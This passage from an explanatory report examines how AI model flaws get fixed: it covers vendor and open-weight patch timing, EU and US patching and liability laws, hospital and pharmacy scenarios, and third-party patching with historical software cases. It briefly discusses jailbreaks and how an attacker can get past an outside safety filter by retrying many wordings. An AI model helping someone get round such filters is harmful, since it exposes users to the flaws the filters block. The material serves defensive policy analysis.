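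How slow would a vendor have to be before open weights did better? Suppose a flaw causes only accidents, and the vendor of a hosted system takes D days to deliver a perfect fix to everyone. The exposure time is then D days. For a comparable open-weight model, somebody publishes a perfect fix on day 10. It reaches 70% of use at once and never reaches the rest. (These numbers are invented.) Over a year, the exposure time for the open-weight model is

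10 + 0.3 × 355 ≈ 117 days

Users overall are therefore better off with the hosted system unless its vendor takes more than about 117 days. Over two years, the limit rises to 226 days, because the 30% remain exposed throughout. But a pharmacy that installs the open-weight fix as soon as it appears is exposed for only ten days, so it is better off with open weights if the hosted system's vendor takes longer than that. A capable deployer may reasonably prefer open weights even where a regulator, who has to consider everyone, would prefer the hosted system.

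The table compares the two arrangements for fixes to the weights.

| | System that only the vendor can upgrade | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of building a fix | Usually weeks to months; the vendor has the data and staff, but nobody else can start if it refuses | Minutes for a small edit, which may only hide the flaw; months for retraining, which few can afford; anyone with the skill can start |
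| Certainty of uptake | High on the vendor's own servers; lower for pinned versions, resellers and customers' servers | Low, because each owner decides; people who misuse the model can keep the old version |
| Reversibility | The vendor can withdraw a bad release from its own servers, unless somebody has stolen the weights | Nobody can recall the weights; each owner can return their own copy to an earlier version |
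| Survival of the vendor | A hosted model stops when its servers do; a licensed copy may run on without fixes | Copies keep working, and others can maintain them, usually without the original training data |

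## Laws that require patching and laws that limit it

When a vendor is slow or unwilling to fix a flaw, customers may turn to the law to force a repair or to find out whether they are allowed to fix it themselves. Most legal duties to repair are European. They often set exact deadlines for reporting a flaw but rarely for fixing it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, from phones to desktop programs. It deals with vulnerabilities, defined as weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. That would include a flaw that lets an attacker make an AI assistant leak its owner's files, but not an assistant recommending the wrong painkiller dose, which harms customers without any attack. The Act names two weaknesses specific to AI, corrupted training data and inputs designed to make a model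 fail, but leaves unclear whether every jailbreak is a vulnerability.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" throughout a support period. The period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and it must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Buyers must be able to see its end date when they buy. Security updates must be free, except where a business customer agrees otherwise for a tailor-made product, and each update must stay available for at least ten years.

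Manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. The Act probably covers Claude Code, since the software runs on the user's machine. In spring 2026, Claude Code users received security updates and new features together. If the Act does apply, Anthropic would also have to describe each vulnerability it fixed and how severe it was, though it could wait until users had a chance to install the fix.

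The Act gives less help to customers who stay on an old version. After a major change to its software, a manufacturer may fix only the newest version, as long as existing users don't have to pay for the upgrade or for new hardware or software to run it. A customer who avoids the new version because it behaves differently has no right to a separate fix.

A company that builds another company's component into its product must repair vulnerabilities in that component too. It must also report them to the component's maker and share any fix it has written. A phone maker therefore could not refuse to repair faulty software on the grounds that it came from an AI vendor, although it might need the vendor's help to repair it.

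Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these duties unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, but the reporting rules that began on 11 September 2026 still apply to them. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the reporting platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or another protective measure becomes available.

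That last deadline has a gap, because a manufacturer that never produces a fix never has to send the final report. The national response team that receives the warning can ask for an interim report, and can warn users itself if the manufacturer fails to do so in time. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* adds that manufacturers must report an unknown flaw only if there is evidence that someone has maliciously exploited it. A researcher's private email about a new jailbreak would therefore not trigger the reporting deadlines. Outsiders may report flaws to the authorities voluntarily, but ENISA plans to accept such reports on its platform only in a later phase.

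### How far the Act covers hosted AI

The European Commission adopted non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance usually places software that runs remotely outside the Act. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says the Act covers an app that a user installs on a phone but generally not a web application that people use only in a browser.

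The Act still covers servers as part of an installed product when the product's manufacturer is responsible for the design of the server software and the product needs that software to perform one of its functions. The table applies these rules to AI models. Its answers are interpretations, since no court has ruled on them.

| How people use the model | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
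| Through the vendor's phone or desktop app | Yes, probably including the model on the server | The app needs the vendor's own server to work |
| Through the vendor's website only | Usually not | The user installs nothing |
| Through another company's app, which calls the vendor's API | The app, but probably not the model | The app's maker did not develop the model and is not responsible for its design |
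| Built into a phone or speaker | Yes | The model is part of the product |

The Act can therefore cover a model when someone uses it through the vendor's phone app but not when someone uses the same model, on the same server, through the vendor's website. The vendor would probably fix both at once, since the app and the website share the same weights. But a pharmacy that uses the model through the API may be unable to demand that fix under the Act.

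It is less clear how the Act applies to open-weight models. The Act exempts free and open-source software that its maker does not monetise, but it defines software as computer code and open-source software by its source code. Weights are numbers, and many vendors publish them without the training code. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue further guidance on how the Act fits with the EU AI Act.

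### Compensation for a missing update

Someone injured by a flaw may get compensation even if no regulator has ordered a fix. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even when they were not careless. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* points to an introductory passage that treats AI developers as manufacturers and includes software used over a network. The directive therefore covers hosted models that the Cyber Resilience Act does not.

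A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the product is defective because it lacked a necessary safety update, and the manufacturer had control over providing that update. A manufacturer has this control if it can supply updates itself or through another company.

The vendor of a hosted model can clearly patch it. If a licensed model runs on a customer's isolated server, the vendor can supply corrected weights but cannot install them. The vendor could argue that the customer was responsible for any remaining delay, but only if it had already supplied those weights.

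Courts may also uncover when a vendor learned of a flaw and how long it took to act. If a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the vendor can try to rebut this presumption. The court can keep trade secrets confidential.

The directive sets no deadline for a fix. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and certain losses of private property and data. Only individuals can claim compensation, so the pharmacy could not recover lost sales. A vendor does not admit a defect merely by releasing a better version. In the painkiller case, the vendor might argue that the wrong dose was bad information rather than defective software. It is unclear how courts will treat that argument for chatbots.

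The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A model version first supplied in the EU in November 2026 stays under older national rules, which follow a directive from 1985. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the last day for member states to put the new directive into national law. A person generally cannot rely on an EU directive directly against a private company, so claimants depend on their own country having done this. If a country is late, its courts keep applying the old law, interpreting it in line with the new directive as far as they can.

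### The EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to giving deployers a right to a fix, but the relevant part does not apply yet. That part covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or many AI-based medical devices. Article 20 applies to providers, the companies that put these systems on the market. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers.

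If deployers have reason to believe that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and tell the provider and the national authority.

When an authority finds that a high-risk system breaks the rules, it orders a correction and sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. Few laws set a numerical limit on repair time. The period starts only after the authority has examined the system, and getting the order may take much longer than carrying it out. Tesla's Autopilot recall, for example, came 28 months after the American regulator opened its investigation.

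An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

General-purpose models have separate rules, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model and require its provider to comply with the rules. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk (large-scale harm across the EU), the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The Act sets no standard deadline for these steps. A wrong painkiller dose would hardly count as a systemic risk. A recall also could not retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded.

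These laws probably don't require anyone to fix the pharmacy's chatbot. Its flaw is not a security vulnerability, and a chatbot that answers general questions for a shop is probably not a high-risk system. Unless the pharmacy offers it for a medical purpose, which would make it a medical device, the threat of having to pay compensation may be the strongest legal reason to fix it.

### American state laws

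California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Both set deadlines for reporting but not for fixing flaws.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition mainly covers catastrophic harm, stolen or altered weights that lead to injury, and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

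California's law could make a voluntary deadline enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for not following it. If a company promised in its framework to restrict a model within two days of confirming a critical jailbreak, it would risk a fine for taking a week. This gives cautious companies a reason not to commit to specific deadlines.

The US government can also act without a patching law. Its export-control order on Fable 5 restricted who could use the model but did not require Anthropic to repair anything.

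The table shows the main duties as they stood in early December 2026. Where a European fine has two figures, the higher one applies.

| Law | When a fix is due | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Without delay | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | No deadline | None; injured people can claim compensation | Covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |
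| AI Act, high-risk systems | Immediately; at most 15 working days after an authority's order | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | No standard deadline | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law | No deadline | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
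| New York's RAISE Act | No deadline | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | From 1 January 2027 |

### When a repairer becomes the provider

A deployer that stops waiting for a fix and repairs the system itself may take on the legal duties of the company that made it. This rule makes sense because, as Williams and colleagues warned, a company that changes another company's model may weaken a safeguard without noticing.

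Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if it was not planned in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, though it usually has to cooperate and hand over necessary information. A deployer that patches a system because the vendor is slow could therefore become responsible for it in the vendor's place.

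Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

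Hardly any safety fix would reach this threshold. A common estimate of the number of operations needed for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. Take an invented model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens. Its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10 million tokens about medicine doses would take 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 330,000 times less than the threshold. For a high-risk system, by contrast, even a small change can make the repairer the provider, because the amount of computing does not matter.

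The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is easier on repairers, treating someone who modifies a product as its manufacturer only if the change is substantial and they supply the changed product to others. A security update that reduces risk without changing the product's purpose does not normally count as substantial. If a change is substantial, the modifier is responsible only for the affected part, unless the change affects the security of the whole product. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now Live* adds that the rule treating importers and distributors as manufacturers when they modify a product does not appear to apply yet.

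Under product liability law, too, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then sells it or puts it into service is liable as a manufacturer. They can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part they had not changed. This is easier to prove when the modification is confined to a separate safety classifier than when the model itself is fine-tuned, because fine-tuning may have altered any of the weights.

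### Technical locks and contracts

In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. It could apply to a deployer that decrypts a vendor's files to reach a model on its own server. Whether copyright protects the model's weights is unsettled, but it normally protects the program that loads and runs them.

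Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One existing exemption allows good-faith security research, which includes correcting a security flaw. Another lets owners of medical devices bypass locks for diagnosis, maintenance and repair. But repair means restoring a device to its original specifications, and a model that has made the same mistake since its release may already meet them.

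In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office found that the obstacles researchers described came largely from AI companies' terms of service and control over accounts, which an exemption from Section 1201 would not remove. The request covered only research, so granting it would not have created a general right to patch models. Exemptions also do not allow anyone to sell tools for breaking digital locks, so a deployer without programmers may be unable to use an exemption that applies to it. The next regular decision on exemptions is due in October 2027.

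EU copyright law allows a lawful buyer of a computer program to correct errors in it, unless the contract provides otherwise. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that this can include converting the program back into readable code. It is uncertain whether a model's weights count as a computer program. Even if they do, the vendor's licence may restrict corrections.

For most deployers, the contract with the vendor is the main obstacle to patching. The contract may prohibit them from modifying or reverse engineering the model, or end support for a changed copy. It may also let the vendor close the account of a customer that breaks the terms. But a contract cannot take away an injured person's claim under the Product Liability Directive, so a vendor that prohibits others from fixing its model can still be liable if its own failure to fix it injures somebody.

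### A hospital that wants a fix within a week

Suppose a hospital in the EU uses software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It runs on the hospital's servers under a licence. On a Monday, a radiologist finds that the software has missed 6 of 30 collapsed lungs in images from portable X-ray machines, and the hospital wants a fix by the following Monday. (The hospital and the numbers are invented.)

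Most of the laws above don't help with that deadline. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU regulation. The AI Act's duties for AI in medical devices begin in August 2028. Product liability law may compensate a patient whose collapsed lung went untreated, but it doesn't let the hospital demand a repair.

The hospital therefore has to rely on the Medical Device Regulation and its contract. The regulation requires a manufacturer to immediately correct, withdraw or recall a device if it has reason to believe the device does not meet the legal requirements. The hospital should send the missed cases to the manufacturer and report them to the national authority for medical devices, which can order a correction.

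| Whom the hospital can approach | What it can ask for | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The software's manufacturer | An investigation, and a correction, withdrawal or recall if the device breaks the rules | Immediately, with no number of days |
| The national authority | An assessment and, if the risk is unacceptable, an order to the manufacturer | Within a reasonable period that the authority sets |
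| Whoever sold the hospital its support contract | Whatever repair time the contract promises | Possibly a week |
| The developer of the underlying model, if it is another company | Usually nothing directly, since the hospital has no contract with it | No deadline |

A manufacturer normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident to the authority, or 10 days for a death and two days for a serious threat to public health. If the flaw is in the weights, the manufacturer then has to retrain and test the model. The organisation that certified the device may also have to approve the change, unless it has already agreed to changes of that kind.

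The hospital can protect its patients on the first day without changing the software. It can stop using the software for portable X-rays and have radiologists read all those images. They should also recheck earlier images that the software marked as clear. If the manufacturer still supports an older version, the hospital can test it on the 30 known cases and switch back if it does better than the current one. The hospital may also adjust any settings that the manufacturer's instructions allow.

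Retraining the model would be much riskier legally. The hospital's licence may not permit it, and a change that could affect the device's compliance would make the hospital the manufacturer under the Medical Device Regulation. The regulation makes an exception for devices that hospitals make or modify for their own patients, but only if the hospital manages quality properly, documents its work and shows that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital would have difficulty showing this if another company sells software that reads portable X-rays well. A patient injured by the modified software might also be able to sue the hospital as its manufacturer.

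The hospital would face the same practical problem in the United States, where no general rule entitles it to a corrected model within a week. It must report to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days if the device may have caused or contributed to a death, and the FDA can order a recall in serious cases.

The hospital could have negotiated a deadline for fixes when it bought the software. A one-week deadline for retrained weights would often be unrealistic, and a manufacturer that agreed to it might skip tests. A more useful contract would require the manufacturer to confirm a serious flaw and recommend a restriction within a day, then deliver a tested correction by an agreed date. It could also let the hospital keep an earlier version ready, and end the contract without penalty if the manufacturer missed the date.

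## Third-party and delegated patching

A deployer that can't get a fix from the vendor in time may make one itself or ask someone else for one. In third-party patching, someone other than the vendor fixes or shields the system, with or without the vendor's consent. Delegated patching is third-party patching authorized in advance by the vendor, a contract or a law.

What an outsider can repair depends mainly on their access to the model. The table is ordered from no access to full access, and its times are rough estimates for a competent team.

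| Access | Option | What it can fix | What it cannot fix | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Filter around the model | Bad requests or answers that somebody can describe | Attacks in a new disguise | About a day |
| None | Narrower tools and permissions | Harmful actions | Harmful advice | Hours |
| None | Another model | Flaws that only the old model has | Flaws that both models share | Hours if already tested, otherwise weeks |
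| Partial | Cloud company's own safeguards | The same as a filter, for all its customers at once | Flaws that matter in only a few products | A day to several weeks |
| Partial | Fine-tuning through the vendor's service | Wrong facts in the deployer's own variant | Other customers' copies | Days to weeks |
| Full | Add-on or retrained weights for an open-weight model | The model's own behaviour | Copies whose owners don't install it | Hours for an add-on, months for full retraining |
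| Full | Weights held in escrow | The same, after their release | Almost anything, without tests, chips and staff | Months |

### Changes from outside the model

A deployer can check all of a model's inputs and outputs. The pharmacy could write a program that looks for the painkiller's name in each answer and compares the recommended dose with a maximum its pharmacists entered. If the dose is too high, the program instead sends an answer a pharmacist wrote beforehand, so the customer gets the right dose even though the model still makes the mistake.

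Such a program is easy to write, but users can easily bypass it by accident. It might miss an answer that counts tablets instead of milligrams, or one in Polish. It also has to hold each answer until the check is complete, so customers wait longer for the first word.

A classifier handles varied wording better. Peng and colleagues' best classifier cut the success rate of even unfamiliar variants of known attacks by more than 90%, and Sangfor can retrain its filter within about a day. Those results concern jailbreaks and forbidden topics, so the pharmacy would have to test for itself how well a filter catches wrong doses.

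If the chatbot can place orders, the pharmacy can also limit the quantity or require a pharmacist's approval. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so a customer can't talk the model into exceeding it.

Changing to another model takes longest, but the pharmacy can save most of that time by keeping a second model tested and ready.

### Waiting 30 days or adding a filter tomorrow

Suppose the vendor promises a perfect fix in 30 days. By tomorrow, the pharmacy could have a filter that catches 80% of wrong doses but also blocks 1% of harmless answers. The chatbot gives 5,000 answers a day, ten of them with a wrong dose. (All these numbers are invented.)

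| Over 30 days | Wait for the vendor | Add the filter tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses that reach customers | 300 | 10 + 29 × 2 = 68 |
| Harmless answers blocked | 0 | About 1,450 |
| Exposure time | 30 days | 1 + 0.2 × 29 = 6.8 days |

The filter prevents 232 wrong doses and blocks about six harmless answers for each one. If every blocked customer talks to a pharmacist for three minutes, the conversations take about three hours of staff time a day. Since a wrong dose could damage someone's liver, the pharmacy should add the filter. It should also send all dosage questions to a pharmacist until the filter is ready, which would prevent the ten wrong doses on the first day.

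The date of the vendor's fix has a limited effect on the case for the filter. If the fix arrived after ten days, the filter would still have blocked about six harmless answers for each wrong dose it caught. A shorter wait would make the work of building the filter harder to justify.

The same filter would be a poor defence against deliberate misuse. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting through, someone who tries ten wordings of a request has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. The pharmacy would also have to suspend users after a few blocked attempts.

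### Cloud companies and fine-tuning services

A cloud company that resells a model can put a filter around it for all its customers at once. Microsoft already does this with OpenAI's models. On Bedrock, where vendors cannot access the running copies of their models, AWS is the company best placed to protect customers from a flaw in an old model.

A cloud company doesn't know what each deployer's product is for. A filter strict enough for a children's homework assistant would ruin a tool for crime novelists. Cloud companies therefore tend to filter broad categories such as violence and leave the rest to deployers.

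Fine-tuning through the vendor's service changes only the weights of the deployer's own variant. A pharmacy could use it to correct a wrong dose in its own chatbot, but other customers' chatbots would still give the wrong dose. The vendor also decides which models customers may fine-tune and can end the service, as OpenAI is doing for new training on its self-service platform in January 2027.

### Open weights and escrow

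Anyone with a model's weights can retrain them or train a small add-on, then share the result if the licence allows. For example, a health service could train one prefix of the kind Arif and colleagues propose and give it to hundreds of pharmacies that run the same open-weight model.

A customer of a closed model can ask the vendor to put the weights in escrow. The vendor deposits a copy with a neutral company, which releases it if an agreed event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. Software buyers have long made such arrangements for source code.

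A customer with the weights and the software to run them could keep using the old model, but fixing its flaws would take much more hardware and expertise. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, needs 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. Fine-tuning all of them in the usual way takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 200 chips, because training also has to store the size of each correction and running averages of earlier ones. Training a small add-on instead takes far fewer chips, but still dozens, along with engineers who have worked on models of that size.

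The vendor's tests are even harder to replace. Without them, the customer can confirm that the repaired model gives the right painkiller dose, but may not notice that it now gives worse advice about pregnancy or agrees to dangerous requests it used to refuse. The customer can't look for these changes by reading the model, as a programmer could with source code.

A useful deposit would include the regression tests with their pass marks, a list of known flaws, the safety classifiers and the training examples from the last round of fine-tuning. The customer would also need a contract for computing power and a team that had practised patching the model. Once a year, the vendor could plant a flaw in a copy of the model to test whether the team could fix it.

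### The unofficial Windows patch of 2005

Outsiders have patched ordinary software for decades. In late December 2005, attackers began to exploit a flaw in how Windows handled Windows Metafile (WMF) pictures. A picture could contain a command that made Windows run the attacker's program. Frantzen (2006), in *New exploit released for the WMF vulnerability*, warned that opening a folder containing such a picture could be enough to run the program. Microsoft planned to release a fix on 10 January.

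On 31 December, Ilfak Guilfanov, an independent programmer, published his own patch. It inserted itself into running programs and made Windows ignore the dangerous command, while ordinary pictures still opened. In *Ilfak to the rescue!*, a post for the security company F-Secure, Mikko (2005) recommended the patch largely because of Guilfanov's reputation.

Volunteers at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, checked the patch more thoroughly. One of them took it apart to confirm that it did nothing besides fix the flaw, and helped Guilfanov extend it to older versions of Windows. The group then signed the file and offered it for download. Many companies refused to install unofficial software, and SANS responded in *Trustworthy Computing* that "you have to trust someone in this situation".

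Microsoft released its fix on 5 January, so users of the unofficial patch were protected up to five days earlier. If Microsoft had kept to its original date, they would have been protected up to ten days earlier. The official fix disabled the same command. Wagner reports in *Microsoft Patches WMF Flaw Early* that Microsoft had finished testing ahead of schedule and cited "strong customer sentiment".

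It is unclear how much harm those five days prevented. McAfee, an antivirus company, detected the attack on 156,000 computers within about a week, but Microsoft (2006) considered the attacks limited and said up-to-date antivirus programs were stopping them. The Storm Center was more worried because a version of the attack published on New Year's Eve had got past nearly all antivirus programs.

The patch also caused at least one regression. According to a message on the Bugtraq mailing list, a user installed it on seven computers, and one of them could not run Internet Explorer until he removed it.

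Like Guilfanov's patch, an outside filter for an AI model stops a dangerous input before the faulty part can act on it. People who don't know the maker would have less reason to trust retrained weights, because nobody can take the weights apart to confirm that they do only what the maker claims.

### Paid patches and backports

The company 0patch sells unofficial patches by subscription. Kolsek (2024), in *Long Live Windows 10... With 0patch*, explains that each "micropatch" changes a few processor instructions in a running program, so users can add or remove it without restarting the computer. The company promised to patch Windows 10 for at least five years after October 2025, when Microsoft's free updates ended. Its two plans cost about €25 and €35 per computer per year, while Microsoft's extended updates would cost businesses $427 per computer over three years. In spring 2026, 0patch (2026)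 was still releasing patches for Windows versions that no longer received official updates.

The company also patches some flaws that Microsoft has decided not to fix, including several in an old login system that many businesses still use. It says its patches for flaws with no official fix yet appear an average of 49 days before the vendor's. That average leaves out every flaw that Microsoft fixed first.

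A similar business could maintain filters for AI models whose vendors are slow to fix them. It could not keep a hosted model running after the vendor switched it off, whereas Windows 10 still runs without Microsoft's support.

Linux distributions, which assemble free programs into an operating system, often backport fixes: they take a correction from a program's newest version and apply it to the older version their users have, so users get the fix without the other changes. Customers with a pinned model would like the same. But training spreads a correction over many weights, and nobody can reliably extract it from a new model and apply it to an old one. The nearest substitute is a classifier or add-on made for the pinned version.

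### Debian's change to OpenSSL

Distributors can also introduce flaws into the software they maintain. In September 2006, the Linux distribution Debian changed its copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to silence a warning from a testing tool. The change crippled the library's random number generator. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008) explains that affected computers could then create only 32,767 different SSH keys of a given type and size. People use these keys to log in to other computers, so an attacker could get in by trying them all.

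Debian disclosed the fault on 13 May 2008, almost 20 months after publishing the faulty version. In *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, Weimer (2008) told users to install the corrected version and then replace every key the faulty one had made, because reversing the patch did not make those keys safe.

In *The perils of security tools*, OpenSSL developer Ben Laurie (2008) blamed distributors for "fixing" code they did not understand, and he wanted them to send their changes to the original developers instead of patching their own copies. Jonathan Shapiro, in a reply quoted by Bellovin (2008) in *The perils of security tools*, objected that even good developers do not always respond fast enough, so distributors sometimes have to patch their own copies.

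Review by OpenSSL's developers might not have caught the fault in Debian's change. Cox (2008), in *The Debian/Ubuntu SSL bug*, noted that Debian had proposed the change on OpenSSL's mailing list and nobody had noticed the danger. Cox, who worked at Red Hat, agreed with another developer that each patch should record whether the original project had accepted it and, if not, why. Such a record helps later reviewers, but only a test of the keys themselves would have exposed the fault.

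### A delegated right in detail

If outsiders had an agreement in advance, they would not have to improvise as the WMF volunteers did. For example, a pharmacy chain, an AI vendor and the cloud company that hosts the vendor's model could sign a contract with terms like those below.

The cloud company holds the right because it runs the copies and can protect every customer at once. But it may also sell a competing model, and so have a reason to exaggerate the flaws in the vendor's model. The contract therefore names an independent assessor, such as a testing laboratory, that neither company can dismiss alone. If the model ran on the pharmacies' own servers, a maintenance company could hold the right instead.

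The right takes effect when the assessor confirms a flaw that could seriously injure someone and the vendor has neither fixed nor contained it within five days. It also takes effect if the vendor ignores a report for two working days or goes out of business. The vendor does not grade the flaw's severity, because it could then prevent the right from taking effect by calling the flaw minor.

Once the right takes effect, the cloud company may add or retrain a safety classifier, add an instruction to the system prompt, or switch off tools. It may only make the system more restrictive, unless the assessor agrees that an existing filter is causing harm. It may change the weights only if the vendor has closed or abandoned the model and the assessor finds that no change outside the weights is enough.

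Before release, the assessor tests the patch on 59 harmful cases that its makers have never seen, and the patch must block all of them. A filter that misses 5% of such cases would pass only about once in 20 attempts (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The patch must also block no more than 2% of ordinary questions and pass the regression tests that the vendor deposited when it signed the contract. In an emergency, the cloud company may release the patch after the first test and complete the others within two days.

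The cloud company and the assessor both digitally sign the patch, which shows who approved it and whether anyone has altered it since. They use their own keys so that nobody mistakes the patch for the vendor's. A shared log records what they changed, why, and whether the vendor has accepted the patch.

Each patch expires after 90 days unless the assessor renews it, or sooner if the vendor's own fix passes the same tests. The cloud company keeps the previous configuration and must be able to restore it within an hour. The Debian fault outlasted the faulty code, so the log must also let pharmacies identify customers who received answers while a bad patch was in place.

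The vendor remains liable for the original flaw, and the cloud company is liable for any harm its patch causes and carries insurance for that harm. If the vendor missed the deadline, it pays for the work. These terms divide the cost between the companies, but at least in the EU they cannot take away an injured customer's legal claim.

No frontier developer is widely known to have given an outsider the right to change the weights of a closed model that other customers use, though a confidential contract with a government or a cloud partner could contain such a right. Vendors openly allow narrower measures, such as fine-tuning a private variant or running a cloud company's own filters.

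### Vendors' objections

Vendors have good reason to worry about theft, because every extra copy of the weights is another target. But most of the patches in this design don't require access to the weights. If a repair does, engineers could work on the cloud company's machines without permission to download them. Escrow is harder to justify, because it creates another copy. If a model could help somebody build a weapon, the risk of theft may well outweigh the benefit of keeping a pharmacy's chatbot repairable.

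Patches from different sources can also conflict. A second company, ESET, published its own WMF patch the day before Microsoft's arrived. *Another Unofficial WMF Patch Released* (Naraine, 2006) quotes Kevin Kean of Microsoft as saying, "We are not testing our patch against any other patch." The Storm Center advised users to remove unofficial patches before installing the official one. AI patches can interfere with one another too. Arif and colleagues found that averaging two learned prefixes undid one of the fixes. A single holder and an expiry date would prevent most conflicts, provided the cloud company removed its patch before the vendor's fix went live.

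Casper and colleagues point out that long chains of modification make it harder to determine who is accountable for harm, and easier for one participant to introduce harmful behaviour. A vendor could reasonably fear being held liable for another company's mistake. If the patch is a separate filter and the log is complete, investigators can run the same question with and without the filter to see whether it caused the harm. Separating the causes is harder when two companies have trained the same weights.

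Vendors may also say that outsiders can't test patches as well as they do. Microsoft's *Vulnerability in Graphics Rendering Engine Could Allow Remote Code Execution* (2006) makes this argument, noting that the company checks its fixes for compatibility and releases them in 23 languages at once. MCPmag's *Security Watch* (2006) adds that users can't tell a well-meant patch from malware unless they can verify its source. Signatures let them do that. The testing argument is a strong one against permanent outside patches, but a temporary filter for a pharmacy only has to work in the pharmacy's product, which the pharmacy can test better than the vendor can.

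### Who gets the fix first

Companies that patch other people's software have to decide who receives each fix first. In *Security and Vendor response*, a report for the British open-technology organisation OpenUK, Saini (2026) argues that fixes for open-source software increasingly reach paying or vetted members before everyone else.

Chainguard, a security company, launched a clearing house called Athena in June 2026. Members submit flaws, many of them found by AI models, and receive patched software before the flaws become public. Within about three weeks, Chainguard reported having processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities. IBM and Red Hat sell backported fixes by subscription through Project Lightwell, which they describe as a $5 billion commitment. They at first reserved its premium tier for financial companies. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives its most permissive cybersecurity model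 only to approved defenders. It also pays researchers to help the maintainers of more than 30 open-source projects, though Saini considers this part small compared with the commercial parts.

The companies justify early access by saying that attackers can turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours. Saini accepts that this may be right, but objects that a shared resource now gets repaired first for those who can pay. Red Hat has promised to offer its fixes to the original projects. Whether such promises work depends on how many fixes get from members to the public version and how long they take, but no vendor publishes either figure.

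The case for early access is weaker for AI filters. A filter on a cloud company's servers reveals much less to attackers than a published code patch, because they can't download it and compare it with the old version. A delegated right to patch could therefore require the holder to protect all customers of a hosted model at the same time, whatever they pay.
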